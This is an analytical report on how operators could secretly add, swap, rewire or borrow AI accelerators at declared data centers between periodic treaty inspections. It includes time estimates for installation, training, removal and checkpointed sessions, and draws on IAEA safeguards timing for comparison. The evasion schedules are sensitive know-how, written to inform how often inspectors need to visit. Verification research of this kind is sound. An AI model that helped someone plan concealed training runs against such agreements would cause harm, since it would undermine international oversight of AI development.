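# Reversible modifications between periodic inspections of declared compute facilities

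## Declared compute facilities and the gap between inspections

Training a large AI model takes hundreds or thousands of specialized chips running together in a data center for weeks or months. Several proposals for agreements on AI rely on this fact. States or companies would report their data centers, and nobody would be allowed to train a model with more than an agreed amount of computation. Inspectors would visit the data centers only from time to time, so the agreements would be weakest between visits.

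Suppose inspectors visit a data center on March 3 and find exactly what its owner declared. On March 6, trucks deliver 1,000 extra accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as data-center GPUs). Technicians have them running by March 16, train a prohibited model on them until March 28, and remove them by April 4. The inspectors return on April 14, check the hardware again, and find exactly what the owner declared. Both inspection reports are accurate, even though technicians trained a prohibited model between the visits.

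The installation and removal times in this example are illustrative round numbers. The twelve days of training are a little firmer, because they scale up a calculation in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for halting work on superhuman AI. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations on a chip). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators would need two years to reach that total, on assumptions they call realistic but optimistic. A thousand H100s would need just under twelve days if they worked together as efficiently as 16 do. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computation to train.

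### What a visit can confirm

A declared facility is a site that its owner or state has reported to an inspecting body, with a description of what it contains and does. Under the draft treaty, every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility. Each state would submit a register of these clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the accelerators and the connections between them.

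Once inspectors have checked such a register against the building, it becomes the baseline with which they compare what they find on later visits. A useful baseline would probably cover more than the chips. The nuclear equivalent is design information, which, according to the glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022), includes the layout of a plant, the form, quantity, location and flow of its nuclear material, and its accounting procedures. For a data center, the matching items would be the floor plan, the position of each rack, the network links, and the capacity of the power supply and cooling.

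What inspectors can detect depends on what they look for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech procedure in which countries report their data centers and inspectors confirm that a random sample of the expected chips is present, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. This procedure could miss 1,000 extra accelerators, even while they were running, because inspectors sample only from the list of declared chips. To find additions, inspectors would have to search the building for unregistered equipment, which takes longer.

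Even a thorough search shows only what the site contained that day. Inspectors who conclude from two matching visits that nothing happened in between are assuming that the equipment stayed put. That assumption is safe for walls and transformers but not for servers, which two people can slide out of a rack. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding cameras and perimeter controls if routine visits might be too infrequent to detect chips being moved and used.

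The violator also keeps what it gained after the chips are removed. A training run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that anyone holding the weights of an illicit model can copy them undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware. Temporary changes are well suited to the kind of opponent Shavit's monitoring scheme was designed for, one that would benefit from breaking the rules but does so only if it can still appear compliant.

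One reason such an opponent might cheat at a declared site is that a large secret one would probably be hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate secret data centers down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents (computing capacity measured in units of one H100 chip), while a declared site has an innocent explanation for its heat and electricity use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises a similar possibility, in which violators run small experiments on secret clusters and then use the larger monitored ones for training. For a run that needs only 1,000 chips, a warehouse might do just as well, since Scher and colleagues call it unclear whether authorities could find a cluster of that size. Temporary changes to declared sites therefore matter most when the run needs many thousands of accelerators, or when most of the accelerators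 the violator could use are already declared.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats checking how known data centers are used and searching for hidden ones as separate tasks. The March example falls between the two, because the chips come from a hidden stock but run at a known site.

### Four ways to change a site and change it back

A reversible modification is an undeclared change to a declared facility that the operator undoes before the next inspection, so that the facility still appears to match its baseline. Time to completion runs from the arrival of the first undeclared accelerator to the end of the training run. In the example, this takes 22 days, from March 6 to March 28. Exposure time, 29 days in the example, also includes the removal and so covers all the days on which a visiting inspector could see the change.

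This difference affects what an inspection can achieve. Inspectors who arrive on day 15 can stop the run, while those who arrive on day 25 find half-empty racks and can report a violation, but the weights may already have been moved elsewhere. The operator avoids detection in this example because the 29 days of exposure fit into the 42 days between visits. If the operator had used the same 1,000 chips for a run the size of DeepSeek-V3, training alone would have taken five weeks, and the April visit would have fallen in the middle of it.

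**Adding accelerators** is the simplest modification. The operator needs unregistered chips, along with rack space, power and cooling, which may be spare or freed by switching off declared machines. The chips could be smuggled or come from small holdings exempted by the draft treaty, which lets owners keep fewer than 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities as long as nobody combines them or rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring. Sixty-seven holdings of 15 would supply the March example. Scher and colleagues do not expect many loose chips to remain unaccounted for after the first inventory. If they are right, a large stock would be hard to assemble this way.

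**Replacing declared accelerators with faster ones** leaves the chip count unchanged. The operator replaces the registered chips with newer ones in the same positions, trains, and then restores the originals. Chips that are twice as fast halve the training time. An inspector who only counted chips would miss the swap even during the training run. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors also read each chip's unique identifier, which would expose the swap while the newer chips were installed.

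**Rewiring** matters under agreements that allow large numbers of chips but restrict the connections between them. Scher and Thiergart describe one such arrangement, in which groups of 128 chips have fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry the text that a finished model produces for its users, but they are too slow to be useful for carrying gradients, the corrections that chips must exchange at every step of training. An operator who ran extra cables and switches between the groups would have one large training cluster, and every serial number would still match the register. Because no undeclared accelerators enter the building, time to completion has to be measured from the first changed connection.

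**Lending accelerators between sites** uses chips that are already on the register. A state with ten declared facilities could take 200 accelerators from each, gather the 2,000 in one hall for a month, and return them before the next round of inspections. This works only if the state can predict when inspectors will visit the hall and all ten facilities. The draft treaty would also require 14 days' notice and approval for every transfer, so an unreported one would itself be a violation, though someone would still have to detect it. Moving hardware may become less necessary, because Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together over a network.

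An operator could combine these. It could also run a prohibited job on declared accelerators without changing the hardware. Detecting that would require verifying what the chips compute.

Lasting changes are easier to detect. If the operator builds a new hall or a second substation, the next inspector can find it, whenever the visit comes. Satellites may see the construction too, although Scher and Thiergart doubt that images can show whether a data center houses AI chips. Permanently removing declared accelerators also leaves a lasting discrepancy, because their serial numbers stay on the register. Reversible modifications are therefore roughly limited to what fits the site's existing space, power and cooling, plus whatever generators and chillers can be trucked in and out.

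### Misuse and borrowing in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have worked with this problem for decades. The IAEA verifies that states keep their commitments to use nuclear material peacefully. The best-known violation it looks for is diversion, the removal of declared material from peaceful use. Its glossary lists misuse separately. Under the comprehensive agreements that most relevant states have signed, misuse means the undeclared production, processing or use of nuclear material at a declared facility. In the IAEA's example, a reactor operator inserts undeclared uranium targets, irradiates them to make plutonium, and removes them. The declared fuel never leaves, so inventories of it taken before and after could match.

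The March data center has the same structure, with an undeclared input, a declared site that supplies the expensive infrastructure, and a product that leaves before the inspectors return. Nuclear inspectors have more time to detect the violation, because the state must still extract plutonium from the irradiated targets and turn it into metal weapon components. The time needed to convert material into such components, which the IAEA calls conversion time, helps determine how quickly inspectors need to detect a violation. A model is usable much sooner after its training run ends, although developers usually train it further before releasing it.

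The glossary lists borrowing as a method of concealment. A state that has diverted material brings in replacement material from another of its facilities during an inspection, so that the inspectors find the expected amount. The timing is the reverse of the March example, because the site is in order only while the inspectors are there. A data center operator could do the same with accelerators by lending out its declared chips for months and filling the racks with someone else's for the two days of a visit. Inspectors of data centers have an advantage over those who check bulk material by weight, since accelerators can carry individual serial numbers and a borrowed chip would have the wrong one. The glossary also mentions replacing missing items with dummies, such as dummy fuel assemblies. The data center equivalent would be an empty server case, which inspectors could expose by asking the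 operator to switch it on.

### Agreements that would depend on inspections

Operators would have reason to attempt reversible modifications under three kinds of agreement. The most direct is a limit on training compute. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. The second is a pause, which would stop the training of more capable models for some period and tempt violators to finish one run while everyone else had stopped. The third is a chip registry. It does not limit anything by itself, but the other two agreements would need one, and an operator that lends or swaps accelerators makes the registry inaccurate.

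No international agreement of any of these kinds was in force in early December 2026. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist. Interest has grown since. In September, Stokel-Walker (*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies backed the idea but did not help work out the details. The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents, according to Berkowitz (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). AsiaOne (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026) reported that the two presidents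 agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither announcement included a limit on training or a right to inspect data centers.

The closest AI developers came to a commitment was a one-page safety pact that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) noted that the pact states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

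Periodic inspection has come closest to becoming law in the US Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop exported accelerators from being smuggled onward to places such as China. On December 3 its supporters were still trying to get chip controls into the annual defense bill, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that they had just won over the chair of the Senate Banking Committee. The version that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among several ways of securing chips, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved location. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal experience, objects to the word "periodic" and argues that unless inspections are random or come at very short notice, the buyer can move incriminating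 equipment off-site before the auditors arrive.

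## How long it takes to install accelerators, train a model and remove them

An operator who knows when the auditors are coming must get the accelerators to the site, install and test them, train the model, and remove the hardware before they arrive. The March example allowed ten days for installation, twelve for training and seven for removal. Accounts of real clusters suggest that installation and removal could take less time than that, but training would probably take longer.

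### Delivery, installation and testing

The best-known fast installation is Colossus, the cluster that xAI built in Memphis in 2024. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied its 100,000 accelerators, reported that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor. NVIDIA did not state how many of the chips were running by then. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years* calls the figure a little misleading, since the whole project took 122 days. That was still quick, partly because xAI moved into a dormant industrial building, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*.

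A violator at a declared facility would skip most of those 122 days, because the building, electricity supply and cooling are already there. The 19 days are a better guide, though probably too long for a small job. About 2,070 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in two weeks, and Colossus had nearly fifty times as many chips. When xAI doubled the cluster, it added roughly 100,000 accelerators in about 92 days, or nearly 1,100 a day. At that pace, installing 2,070 would take about two days, although xAI had a large workforce and did not need to hide the installation.

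A rough estimate of the physical work gives a similar answer. The 2,070 chips fill about 260 eight-chip servers. At about 130 kilograms each, the servers weigh 34 tonnes in total, or a few truckloads. If two technicians need an hour to mount and cable one server, eight pairs working 16 hours a day would finish in two days.

Newer hardware needs less of this work. According to StorageReview, technicians needed about 100 minutes to assemble one compute tray (the removable unit that holds the chips) for Nvidia's previous rack system. The design for its 2026 accelerator, Rubin, makes assembly and servicing 18 times faster, which would cut assembly to under six minutes. Reporters from Tom's Hardware watched someone assemble a Rubin tray in minutes. Manufacturers normally assemble the trays before delivery, so a violator would mainly save time on repairs and on cabling, since the new trays plug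 straight into the rack.

Some of the servers will not work. GreenNode's *The Ultimate Guide to Operating an AI Cluster with 99.5% SLA* (2025), a cloud company's account of setting up 128 H100 servers in Bangkok, reports that nine of them (7%) failed their first tests. It also cites a failure rate of 12% for another company's servers. At those rates, an operator who wanted 260 working servers would have to bring 280 to 295. GreenNode got its faulty hardware replaced through the manufacturers, which would be harder to do with smuggled chips.

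Finding faulty servers also takes time. RDP, a server vendor, recommends running new machines at full load for 48 to 72 hours, because failures cluster early. AMD's *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap* describes tests of the chips, the links between them, and the network. An operator with a hidden stock of chips could first test the servers in small batches elsewhere, so that most early failures happened before the exposure time began, but it could test the full network only at the site. With two days of mounting and cabling and three of testing, installation would take five days. That seems achievable for an experienced crew, but no operator has documented a secret installation of this size.

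### Spare power, cooling and network capacity

The five-day figure assumes that the site has enough space, power and cooling for the new machines. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) estimates that Colossus drew about 300 megawatts for some 230,000 accelerators in 2025. That is 1.3 kilowatts per chip, so 2,070 chips would need about 2.7 megawatts, and the cooling system would have to remove the same amount of heat. A 100-megawatt data center may well have that much spare capacity. A site without it could switch off a similar number of declared machines for three weeks.

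Larger runs are harder to accommodate. By the same arithmetic, 100,000 extra accelerators would need 130 megawatts, and few sites have that much spare power. Adding that capacity would require lasting construction, such as a new substation. An operator planning a run of this size would therefore have to displace declared accelerators or use them for the run.

Cooling also restricts the choice of chip. NVIDIA says its Rubin trays are entirely liquid-cooled, so a hall built for air-cooled servers would need new pipes and pumps to take them. However, Rubin chips need less power for the same work. NVIDIA plans for 40,000 of them in a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts each. If they ran at the same fraction of their peak speed as the 2,070 H100s, about 520 Rubin chips could replace them, drawing half as much power and filling just over seven racks.

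A slow network would leave chips idle while data moves between them. Nvidia says its switches keep data throughput on Colossus at 95%, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet. The company sells the switches, so the comparison may overstate their advantage, but training would probably still take days longer if the operator improvised a network from ordinary equipment. Using spare ports on a suitable existing network would save time and reduce the number of deliveries.

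### Calculating the training time

The length of a training run follows from a short formula:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of accelerators × peak speed × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the arithmetic of training. Chips lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or other chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) counts 16 H100s as 15,840 trillion operations per second, or 990 trillion each. At 40% utilization, a reasonable figure for an experienced team training a conventional model, an H100 does about 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. A thousand of them do 4×10^17 per second, or 3.5×10^22 per day, and reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

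| Total computation | Accelerators | Useful FLOP per second, per chip | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 H100s | 4×10^14 | 29 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2,070 H100s | 4×10^14 | 14 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10,000 H100s | 4×10^14 | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 H100s | 4×10^14 | 29 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 Rubin chips | 1.6×10^15 | 7 days |

In the March example, 1,000 H100s finish training in twelve days because the calculation by Scher and colleagues implies a useful speed of almost 10^15 operations per second per chip. That equals the H100's peak for 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training. A developer could reach it only by switching to less precise 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast, and keeping the chips busy half the time. Some developers do train in 8-bit, so twelve days is possible, but 29 days is a safer planning assumption.

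Even 29 days may be too short. Trinity Large, a model that the American company Arcee AI released in early 2026, took about as much computation to train as the draft treaty would allow. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on 17 trillion tokens (word fragments) with 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. The model uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, so the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives a total of 1.3×10^24 FLOP. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat that this stage of training lasted 33 days. Each chip therefore averaged about 2.3×10^14 useful FLOP per second, little more than half the speed in the table for the older and slower H100.

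Part of the shortfall comes from the type of model, since models that use a small part of their parameters at a time tend to keep chips less busy, although they often learn more per operation. The hardware was also new. Sirovatka and colleagues report recurrent chip faults, which they brought under control with firmware updates. They also tried successive versions of their software to find one that ran well on B300s. An operator who replaced declared accelerators with the latest ones might face the same trouble during a run it could not risk prolonging.

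In an interview, Atkins estimated that the previous generation of chips, which includes the H100, would have needed "two to three months", though he had not tried it. If he had the same number of chips in mind, a run of exactly 10^24 FLOP on 2,070 H100s would take between 45 and 67 days. His estimate is still a reason not to treat 14 days as typical.

The Rubin row deserves similar caution. It assumes 40% utilization of the chip's listed 16-bit peak of 4×10^15 FLOP per second. The listed peak for 8-bit training is more than four times higher, and at the same utilization the run would take less than two days. However, *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical blog post, predicts that the new racks will run most existing workloads only 1.5 to 2 times faster than the B300 generation. At twice the speed Arcee got from its B300s, or about 4.5×10^14 FLOP per second per chip, 1,000 Rubin chips would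 need 26 days.

Companies at the frontier usually train for much longer than the periods above. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimates that the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects growth to stop at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. These companies have no inspectors to avoid and can spread the work over many months. A violator would want to use more chips for less time, and to reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days it would need to find 100,000 accelerators and a place to run them.

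### Removal and the 21-day example

Companies publicize how fast they install clusters but have little reason to time their removal, so the closest evidence comes from maintenance. Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster* describes cooling hoses that a technician can disconnect with one hand before sliding the trays out of the rack. If two people need half an hour to disconnect a server and take it to the loading dock, four pairs working 16 hours a day could remove about 260 servers in two days, and a larger crew could do it in one.

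Two days would not be enough if the operator had removed declared servers to make room, because it would also have to return them to their recorded positions, reconnect them and check that they started. Swapping servers could double the handling both when the accelerators are installed and when they are removed. An operator with empty racks would avoid this extra work, which is one reason for inspectors to care about unused space.

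For 10^24 FLOP on about 2,070 H100s, installing the accelerators takes 5 days, training takes 14 and removal takes 2. Time to completion is therefore 19 days and exposure time is 21. The training time is the least certain of these figures. At the speeds Arcee achieved on B300s, training would take 25 days and the exposure time would be 32, so "about a month" is better supported than "three weeks". Atkins's estimate for H100s would lengthen the exposure time to between 52 and 74 days. The 21-day figure assumes a competent operator with spare capacity and a run that goes well. This is a sensible case for inspectors to prepare for, because a schedule that works against a fast violator will also work against a slow one.

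Breakdowns during the run need not add much to the total time. Meta's Llama 3 training on 16,384 accelerators had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to AMD, or about one every three hours. If failures are proportional to the number of chips, a cluster of 2,070 would have about one a day. Arcee kept spare machines ready and set an alarm to go off if the model completed no training step for three minutes. With precautions like these, a daily failure might delay training by an hour or so, and 14 days would become 15.

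### Stopping, resuming and starting from an existing model

Developers recover from such failures with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model and its training state. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* explains that a failed job restarts from the last checkpoint. A violator could also use checkpoints to stop training before an inspection and resume it afterward. At around ten bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a 400-billion-parameter model takes up about four terabytes, which fits on a drive that a person can carry out of the building.

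Splitting the run into sessions shortens each period when the hardware is exposed but lengthens the total, because in the example every session needs its own seven days of installation and removal. Two sessions would expose the hardware for 14 days each, or 28 days in total. Four sessions would take 10.5 days each, or 42 in total, and every additional session would give inspectors another chance to arrive while the hardware is there. The number of chips can also change between sessions. Sirovatka and colleagues moved one of Trinity Large's smaller sister models from 64 accelerators to 512 during training, and another from 256 to 512. A run could therefore begin on a small hidden cluster and finish on a large declared one.

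Algorithmic progress shortens the cycle needed to produce a model of a given capability. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year, with a plausible range of two to six. After one year at that rate, matching a model that had taken 10^24 FLOP would require about 3.3×10^23 FLOP, which the 2,070 H100s would complete in 5 days. Exposure time would drop from 21 days to 12. After two years it would be about 9 days, nearly all of it spent handling hardware. Alternatively, after the first year the operator could keep the 14-day training run and bring a third as many chips.

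Better algorithms would not change how long it takes to break a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but they would give a violator less need to break it. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at exactly that limit to become more capable over time, so their draft would also restrict research on algorithms. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements, finds that detecting hidden capacity becomes intractable as the facilities needed for a given capability shrink. It considers preventing violations inside monitored facilities feasible at lower levels of computation. That conclusion assumes ongoing physical access for inspectors and continuous monitoring of the chips' work, so it does not apply to a site inspected only a few times a year.

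Starting from an existing model saves even more time. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists the time used to further train a model with a focus on Indian languages on H200 accelerators (H100s with more memory). The total is about 53,000 chip-hours, or roughly one day on 2,070 chips. It covers everything from additional training on text through to reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for good answers. The real project took longer because the total leaves out tests, retries and discarded runs. Leading developers also use far more chip-hours for this stage. Still, an operator with a capable set of weights could make a modest improvement with an exposure time of about eight days. At the useful speed in the table, those chip-hours amount to less than 8×10^22 FLOP. A run of that size would need approval under the draft treaty but would be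 well below the size it bans.

| Case, with about 2,070 accelerators | Training | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilization | 14 days | 21 days |
| 10^24 FLOP on B300s at the speed Arcee achieved | 25 days | 32 days |
| 10^24 FLOP on H100s at the speed Atkins estimated | 45–67 days | 52–74 days |
| Same capability after a year of algorithmic progress, on H100s | 5 days | 12 days |
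| Further training of an existing model, 53,000 chip-hours | 1 day | 8 days |

Preparation could add to all of these times. Epoch AI has found that final training runs are a small fraction of the computation AI companies use for research and development, and most of the rest goes into work that never becomes a released model. A violator that already had a tested training recipe could skip much of that work. One without a recipe would have to experiment first, perhaps on small clusters elsewhere, or keep its undeclared accelerators at the declared site for longer.

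### Breakout time

In nuclear negotiations, breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep it at a year or more so that other governments could react. An AI equivalent would run from the decision to cheat until the violator had a model that changed its strategic position. It would include the research, the failed attempts and the later training, so it would usually be much longer than time to completion.

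*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause at the frontier of AI, after which one secretly resumes. The other country's response window is the time the cheater needs to reach the frozen frontier, minus the delay in organizing a response. The agreement does not stop either country from accumulating chips, so computing power doubles every six months and the window shrinks even while both comply. A country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later. If it had as much computing power as the leader from the start, it would need 4.4 months.

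A shorter window requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the parties. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any country's capabilities. The direction of the effect is more believable than the dates, but the effect depends on chip stocks being allowed to grow.

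The same growth would shorten a reversible modification, but only up to a point. If a violator's hidden stock of accelerators doubled every six months, the 14 days of training in the example would fall to three and a half within a year. But the operator would have four times as many servers to carry in and out, so it would need a larger crew to keep the handling to seven days. It would also need almost 11 megawatts of spare power.

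## How the International Atomic Energy Agency sets inspection timing

If a competent violator needs 19 days to install accelerators and train a model, an inspecting body still has to decide how often to visit. The IAEA worked through a similar problem for nuclear material in the 1970s. Its advisers estimated how much material a state would need for one bomb and how fast the state could turn it into weapon parts. The IAEA used these estimates to set target times for detection, though the targets match the estimates only loosely.

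### From an amount of material to a deadline

The model agreement that the IAEA published in 1972 for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty calls for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and aims to deter diversion "by the risk of early detection". The agreement did not define these terms, and a panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, had the job of quantifying them. *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that the group considered the problem for several years and submitted its estimates in 1977. The group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them as such.

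The agency starts from the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out the making of one explosive device. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), it is 25 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for what a state would lose in processing, so they differ from critical masses.

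A state that takes plutonium from a declared store must still make it into metal components for a weapon. The time this takes, called the conversion time, depends on the material's form.

| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds, mixtures and scrap of these | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
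| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In estimating conversion times, the IAEA assumes that the state has already built every facility it needs and tested its processes, for example by making dummy components from substitute materials. It also assumes that all the non-nuclear parts of the device have been made, assembled and tested. The estimates exclude the time needed to transport the material to the conversion facility and to assemble the finished weapon.

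Few states would be so well prepared, but the assumptions make sense for planning inspections. Inspectors at a declared store cannot see preparations at a secret site. A state planning a diversion also has good reason to finish its other preparations before taking any material, because the risk of discovery rises sharply once material goes missing. For the same reason, an operator might test smuggled servers in a warehouse before moving them to a declared data center.

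Detection time is the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. Under the definitions that Cochran reproduces from an earlier edition of the IAEA's glossary, it should roughly equal conversion time unless the IAEA has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The timeliness goals in the last column of the table are target times based on this principle, and the IAEA uses them to decide how often to inspect. The goal equals the longest estimated conversion time for irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, but is at least three times the estimate for metal.

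### Annual inventories and interim visits

The IAEA's inspection goal for a facility has two components. To meet the quantity component, inspectors must be able to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over an accounting period, usually a year, and that the facility did not secretly produce or separate weapon-usable material. They compare a full physical inventory with the operator's records, which can reveal slow diversion in many small amounts.

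The timeliness component covers abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a whole significant quantity at once. An annual inventory could detect this eleven months too late, so inspectors make shorter checks in between. A store of separated plutonium would need a check about every month as well as its yearly inventory.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, reports in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (2017) that in 2000 inspectors fully met the timeliness goals at 85% of facilities with direct-use material, which can go into a weapon without further enrichment or irradiation. They partly met the goals at another 7%. Inspectors could miss three of a facility's twelve monthly checks and still partly meet the goals if the other delays were not too long. The IAEA gave more weight to the quantity component than to timeliness, and did not treat a missed goal as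 evidence of diversion.

### Cochran's criticism

Thomas Cochran, a physicist then at the American environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council, accepts the estimate of 7–10 days for metal. He calculates from the production and shipping dates of the Hiroshima bomb's uranium that Los Alamos made the last uranium components in nine days or less. A state with the same preparations could presumably work as fast today.

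The one-month goal puzzles Cochran because a state could divert metal just after an inspection and finish its components about three weeks before the next one was due. He adds that even a month is far too short for diplomacy, since it does not give the IAEA's staff enough time to prepare a report for its governing board and the board time to report to the UN Security Council.

He also thinks the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. By his organization's estimates, a technically advanced state could build a one-kiloton weapon with 1 kg of plutonium, while a less skilled state would need 3 kg. If the IAEA lowered the quantities, it might have to shorten the conversion times too.

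At large plants, small accounting errors can also hide a whole significant quantity. Cochran considers a pilot plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The fuel contains about 800 kg of plutonium, and discrepancies of 0.5 to 1% are normal, so 4 to 8 kg could disappear within the margin of error each year. At a commercial plant ten times the size, a state could take 8 kg in about a month. More frequent visits would not solve this problem without more precise measurements.

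Cochran recommends setting detection goals at the lower end of the conversion times, but he does not expect that to be enough. His main remedy is to keep states without nuclear weapons from having a significant quantity of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, any enrichment plants, or any reprocessing plants of pilot size or larger.

His arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the goals can be defended on other grounds. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter states from diverting material, although it acknowledges that this effect is essentially impossible to quantify. A state that diverted 8 kg of plutonium would face the next inspection with material missing and perhaps enough components for one bomb. A government might well decide not to take that risk, even if the inspectors would come too late to stop the work.

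This defense depends on what happens after detection. In *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, Roberts (2012) argues that the ability to detect a violation will not deter a state that expects to ignore or withstand the consequences. He notes that there is no agreed international penalty for refusing access or leaving the treaty.

Cost is another reason for longer intervals. According to Heinonen, 58 of the facilities that the IAEA evaluated in 2000 held unirradiated direct-use material. Visiting all of them weekly would take about 3,000 inspections a year. Roberts reports that the IAEA carried out 1,750 inspections of all kinds in 2010. He adds that the amount of material under safeguards, measured in significant quantities, grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while the number of inspection days stayed roughly constant. Under the model agreement, the IAEA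 must also avoid undue interference with facility operations.

Roberts writes that the IAEA rarely met its timeliness goals, which is difficult to reconcile with Heinonen's figures for 2000. Even meeting the goals may not have helped much. Roberts finds that the IAEA appeared to meet them formally in Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea while illegal activities went on, and that it detected violations only in North Korea. Much of this activity took place outside the sites inspectors visited, so more frequent visits to declared facilities would probably have missed it too.

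### Inspection plans for individual states

The fixed goals became part of the Safeguards Criteria, which the IAEA developed between 1988 and 1995. The criteria set the type and frequency of checks according to the facility and its material, regardless of which state the facility was in. The IAEA assumed that any state might have the hidden capability to finish a weapon.

After inspectors learned the extent of Iraq's secret program in 1991, the IAEA began to pay more attention to each state's nuclear activities as a whole. It has written customized plans for individual states, called state-level approaches, since the early 2000s. In 2013, member states asked the IAEA to explain the idea further, and it responded with *Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2014).

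A state-level approach starts with the routes a state could take to acquire a significant quantity of weapon-usable metal. In one IAEA example, a state diverts declared spent fuel, secretly reprocesses it at a declared facility, and makes plutonium metal at a hidden site. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how analysts estimate the time a state would need to complete each route. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped the analysts define a model secret facility with standard processing times, so that the analysts would judge states consistently.

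Analysts group the routes by whether they would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. These periods are much longer than the conversion times because they can include time to build facilities that the older method assumed were ready. The IAEA does more verification on shorter routes and on those involving more sensitive material or processes. For each step, it sets a performance target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain period. The team responsible for the state then chooses how often and how thoroughly to inspect.

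The IAEA can relax its old inspection intervals by taking state-specific factors into account. Cooley and Moran give an example in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*. If the IAEA has found that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use, inspectors might accept a longer detection time or a lower probability of detection for spent fuel there. The IAEA had reached this finding for 75 states, according to a 2026 statement by the EU. By mid-2025 it had applied its latest procedure to 45 such states, and for almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

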